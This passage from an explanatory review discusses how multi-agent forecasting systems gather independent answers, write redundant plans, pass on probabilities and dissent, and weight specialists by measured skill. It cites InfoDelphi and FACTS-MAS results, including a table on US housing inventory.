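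InfoDelphi and the diagnosis system both collect first answers this way. In Chai and colleagues' planner-led system, specialists also search independently, but only after reading the planner's notes. A stricter version would give specialists the original question first and the planner's view later. This works only if they can all attempt the same question. In the investor's case, the planner could ask each specialist for its assigned research and its own estimate of the chance of default before sending anyone a summary.

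**Trying several splits.** Independent answers do not help if every specialist works from the same faulty plan. A planner could instead write two plans, each from the user's original request alone. One might divide the investor's question by source, into news, filings and operations, and the other into smaller questions, such as whether the company can pay its debts and whether lenders would give it more time.

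If a planner writes two plans for each task and each plan is wrong in 10% of tasks, both are wrong in 1% of tasks when the errors are independent. But the same planner may well repeat its mistake. If the second plan is wrong in 60% of the tasks where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 6% of tasks. When the two plans lead to different conclusions, the planner can detect that something needs investigating, but it still has to work out which plan is faulty.

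No one seems to have tested this design directly. A second plan roughly doubles the specialists' work, so a fair test would compare two plans with a single plan that has twice the usual budget. Having a different model write the second plan would also be worth trying.

**Passing on probabilities and dissent.** A summary such as "two of three specialists expect default" omits how confident the specialists were and why the third disagreed. The planner could instead receive each specialist's first and latest probabilities and its main reason. The reasons matter, at least when agents revise their forecasts. In InfoDelphi, exchanging probabilities without reasons gave a slightly worse score than exchanging nothing. In Ao and colleagues' relay, however, probabilities worked better than prose.

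The final step also has to combine differing answers sensibly. InfoDelphi averages the forecasts' log odds, weighting each forecast by the absolute value of its log odds, so forecasts further from 50% count more. This improved its score from 0.196 with a simple average to 0.178 (lower is better). For example, the simple average of 90%, 60% and 30% is 60%, but the weighted rule gives about 78%.

Extreme forecasts were more often right in this experiment. The most extreme quarter of forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94.7% of cases, compared with 62.7% for the least extreme quarter. But the rule gives no weight to an agent that answers 50%, even if that agent has found good evidence that the other two are overconfident. The panel had no planner, so the experiment does not show whether a planner writing a synthesis would treat such dissent better.

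### Weighting specialists by measured skill

A planner with a record of its specialists' past performance can give more weight to the better ones. *FACTS-MAS* (Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan, 2026) describes a forecasting system built on this principle. Its five agents handle past values of the series, economic conditions, seasonal patterns, lasting local characteristics and news events, and each makes its own numerical forecast.

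The system compares each agent's past errors with those of a naive forecast that repeats the last known value. An agent's skill on one occasion is

1 − (agent's error / naive forecast's error)

An agent that only repeats the last value has zero skill, even if its errors are small. The system weights each agent in proportion to e^(*s*/τ), where *s* is the agent's median skill and τ controls how strongly the weights favour better agents. With τ = 0.05, the value used, two agents with skills of 0.30 and 0.20 would receive 88% and 12% of the weight.

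Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on the number of homes for sale in 15 US metropolitan areas. The figures are average percentage errors:

| Forecast | 4 weeks ahead | 8 weeks ahead | 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last known value | 4.19% | 7.23% | 10.81% |
| TimesFM 2.5, Google's general forecasting model | 2.36% | 4.86% | 8.27% |
| Skill-weighted team | 2.12% | 3.62% | 5.73% |
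| Best single statistical model | 1.97% | 3.61% | 5.66% |

The team clearly beat the naive forecast and TimesFM, but not the best single model. At eight weeks, that model was one of the team's own agents and received 97% of the weight, so the other agents contributed little to the combined forecast. On a later held-out period, the two again had almost the same error at eight weeks, 1.93% for the team and 1.94% for the single model. In a second study, of unemployment claims, the best single model was slightly more accurate than the team.

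This method can reduce variety because it gives more weight to the agents with the best individual records, without accounting for whether their errors overlap. Suppose two identical agents each have a skill of 0.30 and a third, with independent errors, has a skill of 0.25. The third receives about 16% of the weight, although its independence could justify nearly half. A better method would also estimate the covariance between agents' errors, which requires more past data.

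Only one of the five agents used a language model. It read disaster declarations and estimated how much each would affect the housing market, but the forecasts were most accurate when the system ignored those estimates. This fits Xu, Tang and colleagues' conclusion that researchers have not shown language models to be more accurate than specialised models at forecasting numerical series. They cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

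The agents and their tasks were also fixed in advance, so the study does not test a planner that chooses specialists for each new question. Such a planner might create a shipping insurance specialist that has never made a forecast. The planner could use the underlying model's record on similar questions, but that record would not show whether the specialist's new brief was good. The housing system had two years of weekly results for estimating its weights, and few planners will have comparable data.
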